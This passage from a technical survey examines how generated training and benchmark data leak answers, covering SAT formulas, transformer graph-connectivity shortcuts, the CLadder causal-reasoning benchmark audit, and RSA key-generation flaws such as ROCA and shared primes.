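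The data may be more useful for training networks to propose assignments. Adding 40,000 generated formulas to the benchmark's training set raised the share of clauses satisfied in small satisfiable formulas from 94.3% to 95.1%.

Pairing would be easy to add. The assignment behind an unsatisfiable formula violates only one of the eight clauses, so reversing a literal in that clause gives a satisfiable twin without running a solver. Both twins would then have the same number of clauses on each set of three variables, but a network could still check whether all eight combinations were present. NeuroUNSAT scored 100% on such pairs. A better repair would vary the contradictions and spread them over many clauses. This could make the labels harder to predict, but the limit Yehuda and colleagues proved for efficient generators would still apply.

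## Graph connectivity and node degrees

Two vertices of a graph are connected if a path of edges leads from one to the other. A program can check this for any graph by exploring outward from one vertex, so connectivity is far easier than satisfiability. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses connectivity to study when a neural network learns an exact method rather than a shortcut.

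The generator plants no answers. It takes 20 vertices, joins each pair with probability 0.08, and then computes which pairs are connected. Two-layer transformers trained on a billion of these graphs solved nearly all new random graphs, where solving a graph means being right about every pair. But they solved almost none of the graphs made of two separate ten-vertex chains or two separate ten-vertex cliques. Neither an extensive search over training settings nor extra layers fixed this.

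A single mistake among 190 pairs fails a graph, so a network can score near zero even if it gets most pairs right. But chains and cliques are simple graphs, and a network that had learned to follow paths should have gotten them right.

### Why degrees predict connectivity

A vertex in these random graphs has 1.52 neighbours on average. When the average is above 1, a large random graph usually has one big component (connected piece) and many small ones. At 1.52, the big component contains about 60% of the vertices. Each extra neighbour gives a vertex another chance of being connected to the big component, so the probability of belonging to it rises from 60% for a vertex with one neighbour to 93% for a vertex with three. Two vertices with three neighbours each are therefore both in the big component about 87% of the time, compared with 35% for two vertices with one neighbour each. These figures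 are for very large graphs, but the pattern also holds in small ones.

Guessing that two vertices are connected when both have many neighbours therefore works well. Degrees give away a planted clique because planting adds edges, but in connectivity problems the link between degrees and the answer is partly inherent, since adding an edge can connect vertices but never disconnect them.

Graphs on which the rule fails are easy to build. In one example with twelve vertices, 1–2–3–4 is a chain, vertices 5 to 8 form a clique, and vertices 9 to 12 form another.

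| Pair | Neighbours of each | Degree rule | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 1 | not connected | connected |
| 5 and 9 | 3 | connected | not connected |

In the two ten-vertex cliques, every vertex has nine neighbours, so a rule based only on degrees has to give the same answer for all 190 pairs of vertices. Of these pairs, 90 are connected and 100 are not.

Such a rule also could not have solved nearly all the random graphs without a mistake, so the networks must have combined it with some real path-finding.

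Degrees can also be informative about other graph properties. *Do Sheaf Neural Networks Use Holonomy?* (2026) describes a partial-input baseline for a prediction task on generated graphs. The baseline is a simple linear model that received the numbers of vertices and edges and five summaries of the degrees, but not the edges themselves. It had a lower average error than two trained graph networks at all five training sizes. This shows that the generated graphs leak information about the answer, but it doesn't show that the networks used that information.

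### Each layer triples the reach

To explain the failure, Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer that keeps each layer's output separate instead of adding it to the earlier ones. Its input is the graph's adjacency matrix A, with 1s on the diagonal. The entry for two vertices in A² (A multiplied by itself) is positive if they are at most two steps apart, and Aᵏ likewise covers pairs up to k steps apart.

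With suitable weights, each layer multiplies three copies of its current table. The first layer turns A into A³ and the second turns A³ into A⁹, in effect joining three known stretches of path end to end. A model with L layers can therefore handle every graph in which connected vertices are at most 3ᴸ steps apart. Ye and colleagues call 3ᴸ the model's capacity. They also proved that any model with L layers and no negative weights fails on some graph whose longest distance is 3ᴸ + 1.

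The experiments matched the formula, although they allowed negative weights. A two-layer model was at least 99% accurate only on pairs up to 9 steps apart, and a three-layer model only on pairs up to 27 steps apart. An ordinary two-layer transformer had the same 9-step limit.

The ends of a ten-vertex chain are nine steps apart, so a two-layer network with suitable weights could have solved the problem. The original two-layer networks still failed, as BERT did on SimpleLogic, which suitable weights could also have solved.

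### What strengthens the degree rule

Whether two vertices are connected does not depend on their names. If a model treats all vertices alike, its weights split into two parts. The path part combines information only between vertices that share neighbours, and repeated layers extend it into longer paths. The degree part adds up information from all vertices, whether or not edges link them. In a single layer, it scores a pair by multiplying the degrees of the two vertices. In the twelve-vertex example, where the model counts each vertex as its own neighbour, the unconnected vertices 5 and 9 score 4 × 4 = 16, while the connected vertices 1 and 4 score only 2 × 2 = 4.

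Early in training, both parts grow, because both raise the scores of connected pairs. In a one-layer model, this phase took about 200 of 10,000 training steps. Once the path part handles the nearby pairs, the degree part's only remaining effects are to raise the scores of pairs in different components, which training penalises, and of connected pairs too far apart for the path part, which training rewards. A two-layer model's path part gives no score to vertices 12 steps apart, so only the degree part can get such a pair right.

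The training data therefore determine which part dominates. If the distances between connected nodes are within the model's capacity, the degree part mostly causes errors and training shrinks it. If many connected pairs are too far apart, training strengthens the degree part.

The proof covers only the simplified transformer, with no negative weights and with all vertices treated alike, although trained models came close to that symmetry without that constraint. To show that the degree part disappears, Ye and colleagues also assume that the penalties outweigh the rewards. This condition depends on the model's scores, so nobody can check it by looking at the generator.

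They proved the opposite result, that graphs beyond capacity strengthen the degree part, only for connected graphs. Few of the training graphs in the main experiment are connected. A graph with 20 vertices and edge probability 0.08 has on average about four vertices with no neighbours, and at most a few percent of such graphs are connected. For disconnected graphs, they identified the two opposing effects but did not prove which is stronger.

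### Training only on problems within capacity

The theory suggests fixing this by discarding every training graph with a distance above 3ᴸ. Ye and colleagues tried several cut-offs on a one-layer model, whose capacity is 3, using graphs with eight vertices.

| Longest distance in training graphs | Result on pairs of chains |
|---|---|
| 2 | solved short chains but failed on longer ones |
| 3 | solved both short and longer chains |
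| 4 | struggled with both |

With the cut-off at 3, the path part grew to nearly 100% of the weights, measured by their squared size. Even with a few graphs beyond capacity, the model still solved the chain problems perfectly as long as the path part made up more than roughly 90% of the weights.

The remedy also worked for ordinary two-layer transformers. After training on 20-vertex graphs in which connected vertices were at most 9 edges apart, they generalised to the two ten-vertex chains and did better on the two cliques.

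This filtering leaves the leak in place, unlike most of the repairs in earlier sections. Vertices with many neighbours are still more likely to be connected in the filtered graphs. Zhang and colleagues balanced the rule counts in SimpleLogic to make them uninformative, whereas Ye and colleagues removed the problems that rewarded the model for using degrees.

An ordinary test might not reveal the benefit. A two-layer model that relies only on paths answers "not connected" for every pair more than nine steps apart, while one that also uses the degree shortcut gets some of those pairs right. The model with the shortcut could therefore score higher on new graphs from the unfiltered generator.

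Three layers can cover 27 steps, and no two vertices in a 20-vertex graph are more than 19 steps apart, so problems beyond the model's capacity cannot explain why adding layers failed to help. The first row of the table suggests that training also needs problems close to the model's limit, and a 20-vertex generator produces none for a three-layer model.

Whether a model learns to use a leak therefore depends on both the generator and how hard it is for that model to solve the problem without the leak. The same graphs can teach one network to follow paths and a shallower one to count neighbours. Making training problems harder can teach a model the shortcut instead of the intended method.

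Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, found a related effect in a transformer that applies one layer repeatedly. They proved that, under symmetry assumptions, training mixes the path information with a uniform background in which every pair looks equally connected. The path information gets the weight

κ / (κ + δ),

where κ is the average number of components beyond the first and δ is the error left after the last training loop. Harder training graphs leave a larger error, so the background gets more weight. It ignores edges altogether, which makes it cruder than a degree rule, but it grows for a similar reason.

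Running more loops after training extends the paths but also strengthens the background. One network trained with three loops on four-vertex chains made no errors on 16-vertex chains when run with six loops. It missed connections when run with too few loops and reported false ones when run with too many.

### When harder problems help

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, found that harder training problems can also have the opposite effect. Their graphs have one-way edges and no cycles. Given a start and a goal, the network must name the next vertex on a path between them. The researchers measure difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps a solver must search before it can tell which way to go.

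A simple random generator mostly produces problems with a lookahead of 1 or 2, and larger lookaheads are exponentially rarer. A six-layer transformer trained on 883 million of these problems, with up to 41 vertices, had low accuracy at a lookahead of 5. The same network trained on problems with lookaheads spread evenly up to 20 was nearly perfect on all the test sets. When trained only on lookaheads up to 12, it could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing larger.

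Saparov and colleagues had to remove a degree leak from the second generator. Its basic design attaches several chains to the start vertex, and one chain leads to the goal. The start then has no incoming edge, while every other vertex has exactly one. To hide this difference, they added a chain leading into the start and extra vertices with varying numbers of incoming and outgoing edges. They did not measure how much the leak would have helped. They attribute the failure of the network trained on simple random graphs to a lack of hard examples, not to degrees.

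These results fit those of Ye and colleagues if the harder problems were within the network's capacity. Saparov and colleagues traced the computation inside the successful networks and found that the networks store, for each vertex, a set of vertices reachable from it, and that each layer merges these sets. The reach can double with every layer, so six layers could in principle cover 64 vertices, more than the graphs contained. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves a similar doubling for a transformer that searches a graph step by step.

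Enough capacity does not guarantee that training succeeds. As Saparov and colleagues increased the size of the graphs, eight-layer networks became less likely to learn even the training problems. In a separate test on 31-vertex graphs, larger networks did not learn more reliably.

The shape of the graph also affects how well transformers learn connectivity. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov (2025) had transformers learn a single graph from examples of connected and unconnected pairs of vertices. The transformers did well on grids with one-way edges, where one vertex can reach another exactly when none of its coordinates is larger than the other's. They struggled with graphs made of many separate chains, which have no such simple rule.

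### Counting mentions in a prompt

A language model usually receives a graph as a list of edges in text, so a vertex's degree is the number of times the list mentions it. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) suspected that models judged connectivity by counting these mentions. In *Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?*, they tested this with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on NLGraph, their benchmark of graph problems in plain language.

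One special test has 120 questions about the two ends of a chain, which are connected but rarely mentioned. The other has 120 about vertices in separate dense clusters, which are unconnected but often mentioned. The table gives accuracy in percent, and its last column averages the two tests.

| Prompt | Ordinary graphs | Chains | Clusters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 74.7 | 51.7 | 60.8 | 56.3 |
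| With solved examples | 83.3 | 45.0 | 73.3 | 59.2 |
| Examples with written reasoning | 85.3 | 40.8 | 85.0 | 62.9 |
| The same, majority of five answers | 82.7 | 44.2 | 83.3 | 63.8 |
| Request for reasoning, no examples | 66.0 | 92.5 | 52.5 | 72.5 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the model relied on spurious correlations such as mention counts. The first row fits this conclusion well, because accuracy fell on both tests. The third row does not fit, because a model that counted mentions should have called the clusters connected, but the tested model did as well on them as on ordinary graphs. Its accuracy fell only on the chains, where it also had to follow long paths.

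The correct answer is always "yes" for the chains and always "no" for the clusters, so a general preference for one answer also affects the scores. That could explain the last row, where the model did very well on chains and poorly on clusters. Averaging the two tests cancels a fixed preference, and the average is still about 18 to 24 points below the ordinary score for the first four prompts. Something about these graphs therefore made them harder, but the experiment does not show that it was the mention counts. Questions about the ends of two different chains would have been a useful comparison, because those vertices have equally few mentions but the answer is "no".

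Later models did much better on NLGraph's hard connectivity problems. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured accuracies of 99% for OpenAI's o3-mini, 96% for DeepSeek's R1 and 75% for GPT-4o. They used only connected pairs and required the model to write out a complete path, which it can't do from mention counts alone. But NLGraph's graphs are so dense that the average lookahead is at most about 1.8. On new graphs with lookaheads from 2 to 800, these models' accuracy dropped abruptly once the problems became complex enough.

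## A causal-reasoning benchmark for language models

CLadder, which Jin and colleagues released in 2023 to test language models, generates yes/no questions about cause and effect. For each question, it selects a causal graph (in which arrows run from causes to effects), a short story and a set of probabilities. It uses these to fill in text templates and computes the answer by formula, so, like the rule-first generator for SimpleLogic, it does not plant an answer.

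The questions come in ten types at three levels. Take an alarm clock that either a husband or a wife can set. An association question asks whether the alarm rings more often on days when the husband sets it. An intervention question asks whether it would ring more often if someone made him set it. A counterfactual question asks whether it would have rung today if he hadn't set it. Some questions use invented words, so that a model can't rely on general knowledge.

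GPT-4 scored 70.4% with a prompt that led it through the steps of causal inference, and Jin and colleagues concluded cautiously that language models may still be "far from reasoning reliably about causality". Others have used CLadder to show progress. Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, report that small models trained on 100 examples can beat larger ones. Vamosi and Forkert (2025), in *CRAwDAD*, had two reasoning models debate their answers. This raised the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3 from 84.2% to 89.4%, which they present as an improvement in causal inference. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues instead that CLadder reveals systematic errors even in frontier models. All three later papers assume that the score measures causal reasoning.

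In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) challenge that assumption. They counted more than 20 other evaluations that use CLadder data. They think high scores most likely come from superficial patterns that models learned from CLadder questions in their training data.

### One question solved two ways

Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025), in *RE-IMAGINE*, reproduce a CLadder question about the couple and their alarm clock. The husband affects both the wife and the alarm, and the wife affects the alarm. The question gives these probabilities in this order:

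| Husband sets alarm | Wife sets alarm | Alarm rings |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 8% |
| no | yes | 54% |
| yes | no | 41% |
| yes | yes | 86% |

In the problem, the wife sets the alarm 74% of the time when the husband doesn't and 24% of the time when he does. The question is whether the husband makes the alarm more likely to ring, leaving aside his effect through the wife.

The causal calculation keeps the wife's behaviour as it is when the husband does nothing. If she doesn't set the alarm, he raises the chance of ringing by 41 − 8 = 33 points. If she does, he raises it by 86 − 54 = 32 points. The weighted average is

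0.26 × 0.33 + 0.74 × 0.32 ≈ 0.32,

so the answer is yes.

A solver could instead compare the first two probabilities, see that 54% is more than 8%, and answer yes. This is correct only by luck, because those two numbers show what happens when the wife changes her behaviour, not the husband. CLadder also asks whether the husband makes the alarm more likely to ring through the wife. With these numbers, that effect is

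(0.24 − 0.74) × (0.54 − 0.08) = −0.23,

so the answer is no, but the comparison would still give yes.

Clarke and colleagues found that the comparison works far better on two other types of question, which ask about a treatment's average effect on everyone and its effect on those who received it. In many of these questions, the first two numbers are the chances of the outcome without and with the treatment. Comparing them and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease" gives the right answer nearly every time, even though some questions include up to seven probabilities.

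This comparison is the correct calculation for some graphs. If no third factor (a confounder) influences both the treatment and the outcome, the difference between the two probabilities is the effect. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (Chen, Chen and Lu, 2026) gives an example from its generator, where the official solution is 0.4358 − 0.0511 = 0.3847.

With a confounder such as severity of illness, a solver has to compare treated and untreated patients at each level of severity and average the differences. But if the treatment works in the same direction at every level, a comparison at one level is enough for a yes/no answer. The near-perfect success of the comparison therefore shows that ignoring the graph seldom leads to a wrong answer on these questions, but it doesn't show that a model which compares the numbers is reasoning badly.

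### What the generator gives away

Clarke and colleagues also found three regularities in the generator's code. In the "easy" version of the dataset, each of the 37 stories with real words has fixed directions of cause and effect, so the story alone often reveals the answer. The "hard" version reverses the directions. Gui and Ji's training method replaces the events in each question with random letters, which would hide this clue, but it leaves the numbers and sentence templates intact.

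The second regularity concerns graphs in which two causes share an effect but don't influence each other. Any question about the effect of one cause on the other has a fixed answer, because that effect is always zero.

The third affects the collider-bias questions, which use the same kind of graph. In Vamosi and Forkert's example, talent and effort both help people get into elite institutions, and the two have a correlation of −0.66 among those admitted. The answer is always "no" if the question asks whether one affects the other, and always "yes" if it asks whether one does not affect the other. The generator never uses the correlation to compute the answer, but the questions are supposed to test whether a model notices that neither cause affects the other. Because the answers are fixed, a model could score just as well by following a rule about wording.

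To measure how much such patterns reveal, Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions and trained a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote on the answer. Its inputs included the length of the question, the first, second and last probabilities, which of them was larger, and whether words such as "increase" appeared. The table compares the random forest's accuracy, in percent, with that of two OpenAI models.

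| Question type | Number | Random forest | GPT-5.5, direct answer | GPT-5.5, with reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect | 1,200 | 96.8 | 96.2 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Effect on the treated | 1,200 | 99.0 | 81.6 | 88.6 | 88.3 |
| Direct effect | 1,200 | 81.2 | 80.2 | 89.6 | 91.1 |
| Collider bias | 432 | 100.0 | 56.9 | 94.5 | 69.7 |
| Counterfactual with fixed rules | 960 | 48.6 | 70.1 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
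| All ten types | 9,866 | 86.8 | 81.4 | 94.7 | 93.5 |

The forest's 87% shows that a solver can do well without seeing the graph. But its "surface features" include some of the numbers needed for the correct calculation. The answer to the question about the husband's effect through the wife depends on four probabilities, and the forest receives three of them. For some question types, it could therefore learn a rough version of the right formula.

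An earlier check found less cause for concern. In *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers to predict the answers to 19 benchmarks, mostly from counts of single words and word pairs. On nine of them, the predictions agreed noticeably with the correct answers. According to Clarke and colleagues, CLadder was among the least susceptible. The two results are compatible, because a classifier that adds up word counts can't compare two probabilities. The section on statistical tests discusses such baselines further.

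The table also contains evidence that frontier models don't succeed by using these patterns. The wording rule for collider questions is the easiest to learn, and the forest applies it perfectly. Yet GPT-5.5 scores only 57% on these questions when it answers directly, and GPT-5.6 Sol only 70% even with reasoning. With reasoning, both models score above 93% on the counterfactuals with fixed rules, where the forest does no better than chance. GPT-5.5 also gains 13 points overall when it reasons before answering, which would be surprising if it mainly relied on a learned shortcut. The models could still be using other patterns that the forest's inputs don't capture.

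GPT-5.5 doesn't seem to rely on the stories either. It scored 94.2% on the easy version of the public data and 94.5% on the hard version. A model that had learned which direction goes with which story should have done badly on one of them.

### Learning the patterns without memorising the questions

A model can memorise the answers to published test questions, but those answers don't help with new questions from a generator. A model can also learn how the generator constructs its questions, which helps with new ones too. GPT-5.5 scored 94.7% on the newly generated questions and between 94.1% and 95.2% on the four versions of the public data. Memorised answers are therefore unlikely to explain much of its score, but knowledge of how the generator constructs questions could.

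To show that such patterns are learnable, Clarke and colleagues trained four open models on public CLadder questions. They chose models with 3 to 32 billion parameters that were unlikely to have been trained on CLadder already. Before this training, the models scored between 52% and 64% on the new questions. All four scored above 80% after training on 2,000 examples and above 94% after 16,000. The training rewarded only the final answer and included no worked solutions.

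All four models improved at about the same rate despite their different sizes, and Clarke and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were learning superficial features. But models learning the correct formula for each of the ten question types would probably show a similar result. The models may also have memorised some answers. With the settings used, the generator can produce only 74 different questions about which variables to adjust for, 432 about collider bias and 960 counterfactuals with fixed rules. The public dataset has 41,748 questions and probably includes many of these. Clarke and colleagues don't report how many of their test questions also appear in that dataset.

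A model may not need any training on CLadder to compare the first two probabilities. Before the extra training, the four open models already scored between 79.5% and 97.3% on questions about average treatment effects. Comparing the chances of an outcome with and without a treatment is an obvious approach and often gives the correct answer.

The evidence that frontier models saw CLadder during training is circumstantial. The data have been public since 2023, many websites host copies, and newer models score higher. But improvements in arithmetic and logic could also explain the higher scores, and developers don't publish the models' training data. Clarke and colleagues cite a stronger hint from an earlier study, in which OpenAI's o4-mini produced CLadder-style text without being asked to. This suggests that one model had seen such questions, but not that it learned shortcuts from them.

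### Deleting the graph and the numbers

In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues deleted the description of the causal graph, the statement that no other causes exist, or both. A causal calculation should need this information, but the accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Without the graph, the questions have no provably correct answer, because different graphs can produce the same probabilities. But a solver can often guess the missing graph. The alarm question lists the chance of ringing for every combination of husband and wife, then the chance that the wife sets the alarm depending on the husband. This matches the arrows in the original graph, and the question mentions an effect "through" the wife. Other questions, such as those about correlations, don't require a causal graph at all. The small drop therefore shows that the graph is mostly redundant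 in CLadder, a serious weakness in a causal benchmark, but it is much weaker evidence that the models weren't calculating.

The researchers then deleted the first probability, the second probability or all of them. Accuracy fell further but stayed 11 to 21 points above 50%, the level they expected from any solver without the necessary information.

That expectation is too low when only one number is missing. Suppose the answer depends on whether the second of two probabilities is larger than the first, and the first has been deleted. If the second is 90%, the missing one is probably smaller. If both numbers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%, guessing this way is right 75% of the time. A competent reasoner asked to guess would therefore beat 50% without knowing anything about the generator.

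This method no longer works when all the probabilities are removed, but the collider questions and the counterfactuals with fixed rules, which make up 14% of the set, never depended on them. Answering all of these correctly and guessing on the rest would give 57% accuracy. Everyday knowledge about the stories could add more, and so could the fixed directions that Clarke and colleagues found in the code. The experiment doesn't separate these two sources, and only the fixed directions are specific to the generator.

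Clarke and colleagues also deleted one word or word fragment at a time from questions about overall probabilities, and asked GPT-5.2 each version 100 times. In one question, removing "hard" from "hard-working" cut the model's accuracy from 100% to almost zero. On a nearly identical question with different variables, accuracy was 8% before any deletion, and many of the deletions raised it to nearly 100%. Such swings are hard to reconcile with a stable method of calculation. But GPT-5.2 scores 74.9% on questions of this type when it answers directly and 99.1% when it reasons first. The erratic answers probably come from the direct mode, so we may not learn much from them about the high scores with reasoning.

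Xu and colleagues had already found a similar weakness in older models. When they added a sentence that changed one of the probabilities, accuracy on CLadder fell by about 20%. The models may have settled on an answer from the original numbers, or they may have struggled with the extra step.

### A second benchmark with different results

If models have learned to reason about causes, they should also do well on similar questions from another generator. Clarke and colleagues therefore tested models on the 1,200 questions in *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025). These questions use invented words, and their events follow fixed rules instead of probabilities. A shortened question might be "Ziklo causes Blaf, and Blaf causes Trune. Would Trune occur without Ziklo?" The real questions involve five to nine events, and exactly half of the answers are "yes".

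Commercial models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than chance, while the random forest scored 79.1%. Reasoning did not improve the scores of GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

The prompt may explain part of the failure, since it asked for a one-word answer. Chen and colleagues measured GPT-4o's accuracy on CounterBench at 52.8% with a plain prompt, 75.8% with a prompt that set out the steps of causal inference, and 89.4% with one that also included worked examples and a final check. The last prompt also raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini models on CLadder's counterfactual questions from 64.2% to 79.0%. But the prompt can't easily explain why newer models that reason before answering also scored at chance.

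Those models may have misunderstood the rules. "Ziklo causes Blaf" doesn't strictly mean that Blaf can't happen without Ziklo, although that is the intended meaning in CounterBench, which states that there are no unmentioned causes. Two doctoral students averaged 97.75% on 200 of the questions, but they had first received practice examples and detailed guidelines. A model that reads the rules differently might give the same answer nearly every time and score near 50%. In Chen and colleagues' tests, three models did this on four of the five question types. Clarke and colleagues report only accuracies for CounterBench, so their results don't show whether the newer models did the same.

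CounterBench also covers only a small part of what CLadder tests. It most closely matches CLadder's counterfactual questions with fixed rules, which make up about a tenth of the new questions. Failure on CounterBench is weak evidence about whether a model can calculate the average effect of a treatment.

The forest's 79.1% is difficult to interpret because Clarke and colleagues describe it as transfer from CLadder but don't specify which data the forest was trained on. Most of its numerical inputs are useless on CounterBench, which contains hardly any probabilities, and the same inputs gave only 48.6% on CLadder's closest equivalent. The score more likely comes from a separate leak in CounterBench. If every rule in a chain is a plain "causes", removing the first event also prevents the last, so the answer is "no". For the answer to be "yes", the rules usually need an alternative cause or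 a negation, and the forest's inputs record whether "or" and "not" appear.

The four open models also improved on CounterBench after training on 4,000 CLadder questions, from about 50% to between 59% and 72%, so they had learned something that carried over to another generator. This is a problem for the claim that the same kind of exposure explains frontier models' CLadder scores, because frontier models should then have done better than chance on CounterBench too. Clarke and colleagues conclude that frontier models don't seem to rely on the transferable features that the forest and the trained models use.

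The audit shows that a high score on CLadder doesn't establish causal reasoning, since a solver that ignores the graph can reach 87%. It doesn't establish that frontier models solve the problems this way.

### Three remedies and their costs

Clarke and colleagues propose three remedies. One is to build a generator so realistic that any patterns in its questions also hold in the real world. They think this is unlikely to work unless the data come from real systems. But the true effect of a cause in a real system is usually unknown without an experiment, so using real data means losing the easy, certain answers that made a generator attractive.

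Another option is to keep the generator and all its questions secret, so that models can't learn the patterns in training. Dorie and colleagues took a similar approach in a competition for causal-inference methods, with some success according to Clarke and colleagues. But then outsiders can't check the answers or look for leaks. Clarke and colleagues found the rule behind the collider questions by reading public code, and the same flaw in a secret generator could go unnoticed for years. Secrecy is also hard to maintain when the models run on their developers' servers, because every test reveals some questions to the developer.

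The third remedy is to train a simple model on the public data and report its score next to those of the language models. This takes little effort and would have shown early on that 87% on CLadder is unremarkable. But a simple model finds only the patterns that its inputs can represent, as the different results of the word-count classifiers and the random forest show. A high baseline also does not show how a language model reached its own score.

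A generator's designers can also make the answers depend more on the graph. Chen, Chen and Lu built a test set that includes only questions with a confounder and requires the size of the effect to four decimal places. Comparing two numbers may still reveal the direction of an effect in these questions, but seldom its exact size. A yes/no benchmark could use matched pairs with the same probabilities and different correct answers, such as the two questions about the husband's direct and indirect effects on the alarm. Any rule that uses only the probabilities would get exactly half of these questions right. Designers would still need to balance the wording so that words such as "through" don't give away the answer.

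## RSA key generators and predictable seeds

RSA, a standard method for encrypting data and signing documents, depends on planted problems. A generator picks two large primes p and q, keeps them secret and publishes their product N. Anyone who can factor N can compute the private key. Hen's factoring formulas hide their answers in the same way and can leak them only through the choice of primes. Some widely used RSA generators have leaked their primes through that choice.

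### Primes with a recognisable pattern

Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017), in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, described a flaw in a software library for security chips made by the German company Infineon. The flaw is now known by the title's initials, ROCA. The researchers worked out the library's method from the statistics of keys that the chips had produced, without ever seeing its code.

The library built every prime in the form

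p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M),

where "mod M" means the remainder after division by M. The number M is the product of the first several primes, 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 and so on, and only k and a vary between keys of the same length. A number of this form is never divisible by any of the small primes in M, so the chip wastes less time testing candidates that turn out not to be prime. Nemec and colleagues think speed was the most likely reason for the design.

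The saving made the primes much less random. A 512-bit key uses 256-bit primes, but k has only 37 bits and a has 62, so each prime has only 99 bits of randomness. The primes would come from this small set even if the chip's random number generator worked perfectly.

If p and q each have the same remainder as some power of 65537 when divided by M, so does their product N, and anyone can check for this pattern using only the public key. As a small example, let M be 11 × 37 = 407. Dividing 65537 by either 11 or 37 leaves 10. The remainders of its successive powers alternate between 10 and 1 for 11, and cycle through 10, 26 and 1 for 37. A number passes this test if its remainder for each divisor is in that divisor's list.

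| Primes | N | N mod 11 | N mod 37 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,231 and 1,321 (toy library) | 1,626,151 | 10 | 1 | pass |
| 1,229 and 1,319 (ordinary) | 1,621,051 | 3 | 7 | fail |

The ordinary number fails both tests because 3 is not in the list for 11 and 7 is not in the list for 37.

An ordinary product of two large primes can leave any of 10 nonzero remainders when divided by 11 and any of 36 when divided by 37, so it passes by chance with probability 2/10 × 3/36 = 1/60. Adding more primes to M makes the test much stricter, because the same exponent must produce every remainder. When divided by 13, successive powers of 65537 leave remainders of 4, 3, 12, 9, 10 and 1. If the remainder is 10 for 11 and 1 for 37, the exponent must be an odd multiple of 3, so the remainder for 13 must be 12. Including 13 lowers the probability of passing by chance to 1/720.

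The real test uses at least 39 primes and takes microseconds. A random 512-bit N passes with probability 2⁻¹⁵⁴, or about 1 in 10⁴⁶. Nemec and colleagues found that the test flagged all of three million keys from the flawed library and none of a million keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library.

The test only detects the flaw. Recovering the primes takes far more work, and the cost depends on the key length. The table gives the published worst-case estimates at 2017 prices. The average cost is half the worst case.

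| Key length in bits | Time on one processor core | Cost of rented computers |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.9 hours | $0.06 |
| 1,024 | 97 days | $76 |
| 2,048 | 141 years | $40,000 |
| 3,072 | 2.8 × 10²⁵ years | $8 × 10²⁷ |
| 4,096 | 1.3 × 10⁹ years | $4 × 10¹¹ |

The work divides easily among computers, so a thousand cores would need at most about 51 days to break a 2,048-bit key, the most common length at the time. Longer keys are not always safer, because the library switched to a larger M at 3,968 bits, and the pattern therefore fixes a larger share of each prime in a 4,096-bit key than in a 3,072-bit one.

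Nemec and colleagues identified tens of thousands of affected keys and estimated that at least tens of millions of devices contained the flawed library. The second figure is much less certain, since few countries or manufacturers publish their keys. In a random sample of 130,152 Estonian citizens, they found 71,417 vulnerable identity-card keys. All 4,414 of the Estonian e-residents they sampled had vulnerable keys. They also found 2,892 affected keys on a public server for encrypted email, but about two thirds were too long to factor in practice.

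### Tracing a key to its software

The investigation began with *The Million-Key Question* (Švenda, Nemec and colleagues, 2016), which showed that a public key often reveals which library or device produced it. The paper lists seven implementation choices that leave visible traces in public keys.

The leading digits of N are one such trace. The first byte of a full-length N can be any number from 128 to 255, but it always lay between 144 and 168 in keys from the Infineon chips that Nemec and colleagues examined. They later found 15 web-server keys that the ROCA test flagged. Most had first bytes well outside this range, so the researchers inferred that a different program was building primes with the same pattern.

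Švenda and colleagues classified more than 10 million web-server keys and 1.4 million email keys by their probable origin. Knowing a key's origin can narrow down who runs an anonymous service, and it lets investigators find other keys from a library with a known flaw, but it usually doesn't help anyone factor the key. Uneven remainders in the Infineon keys led to the discovery of ROCA. The section on statistical tests explains how to judge whether such unevenness could be due to chance.

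### Different keys with a shared prime

An RSA key can look flawless on its own but be easy to factor if it shares a prime with another key. Suppose one device publishes 1,626,151 (1,231 × 1,321) and another publishes 1,623,689 (1,231 × 1,319). Dividing the larger number by the smaller leaves a remainder of 2,462. Dividing the smaller number by 2,462 leaves 1,231, which divides 2,462 exactly, so 1,231 is the shared prime. This procedure, Euclid's algorithm, takes microseconds even for 1,024-bit keys.

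In *Mining Your Ps and Qs* (2012), Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues looked for shared primes in 11.2 million distinct RSA keys, most of which they had collected by scanning the internet. Comparing every pair of keys would have taken 30 years. A method that multiplies all the keys together took 1.3 hours and cost about $5. It factored 16,717 keys, which gave the researchers the private keys of 64,081 secure web hosts, or 0.50% of those scanned.

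Nearly all the affected machines were routers, firewalls and similar devices that create their keys when first switched on. A computer gathers randomness from unpredictable events such as keystrokes and disk timings, but a new router may have had almost no such events. Heninger and colleagues imitated such a device by turning off some of Linux's sources of randomness. In 1,000 restarts, the system produced the same random output every time at the point where a server would normally create its key.

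Devices with identical randomness should generate identical keys, but some generated keys that shared only one prime. The researchers traced this to programs such as OpenSSL, which mix in the current time, in whole seconds, during key generation. If the clock ticks after two devices have found the same p but before they have found q, they can find different values of q. Some IBM management cards had a cruder problem. All 576 that the researchers found had keys made from the same nine primes, which allow only 36 different products.

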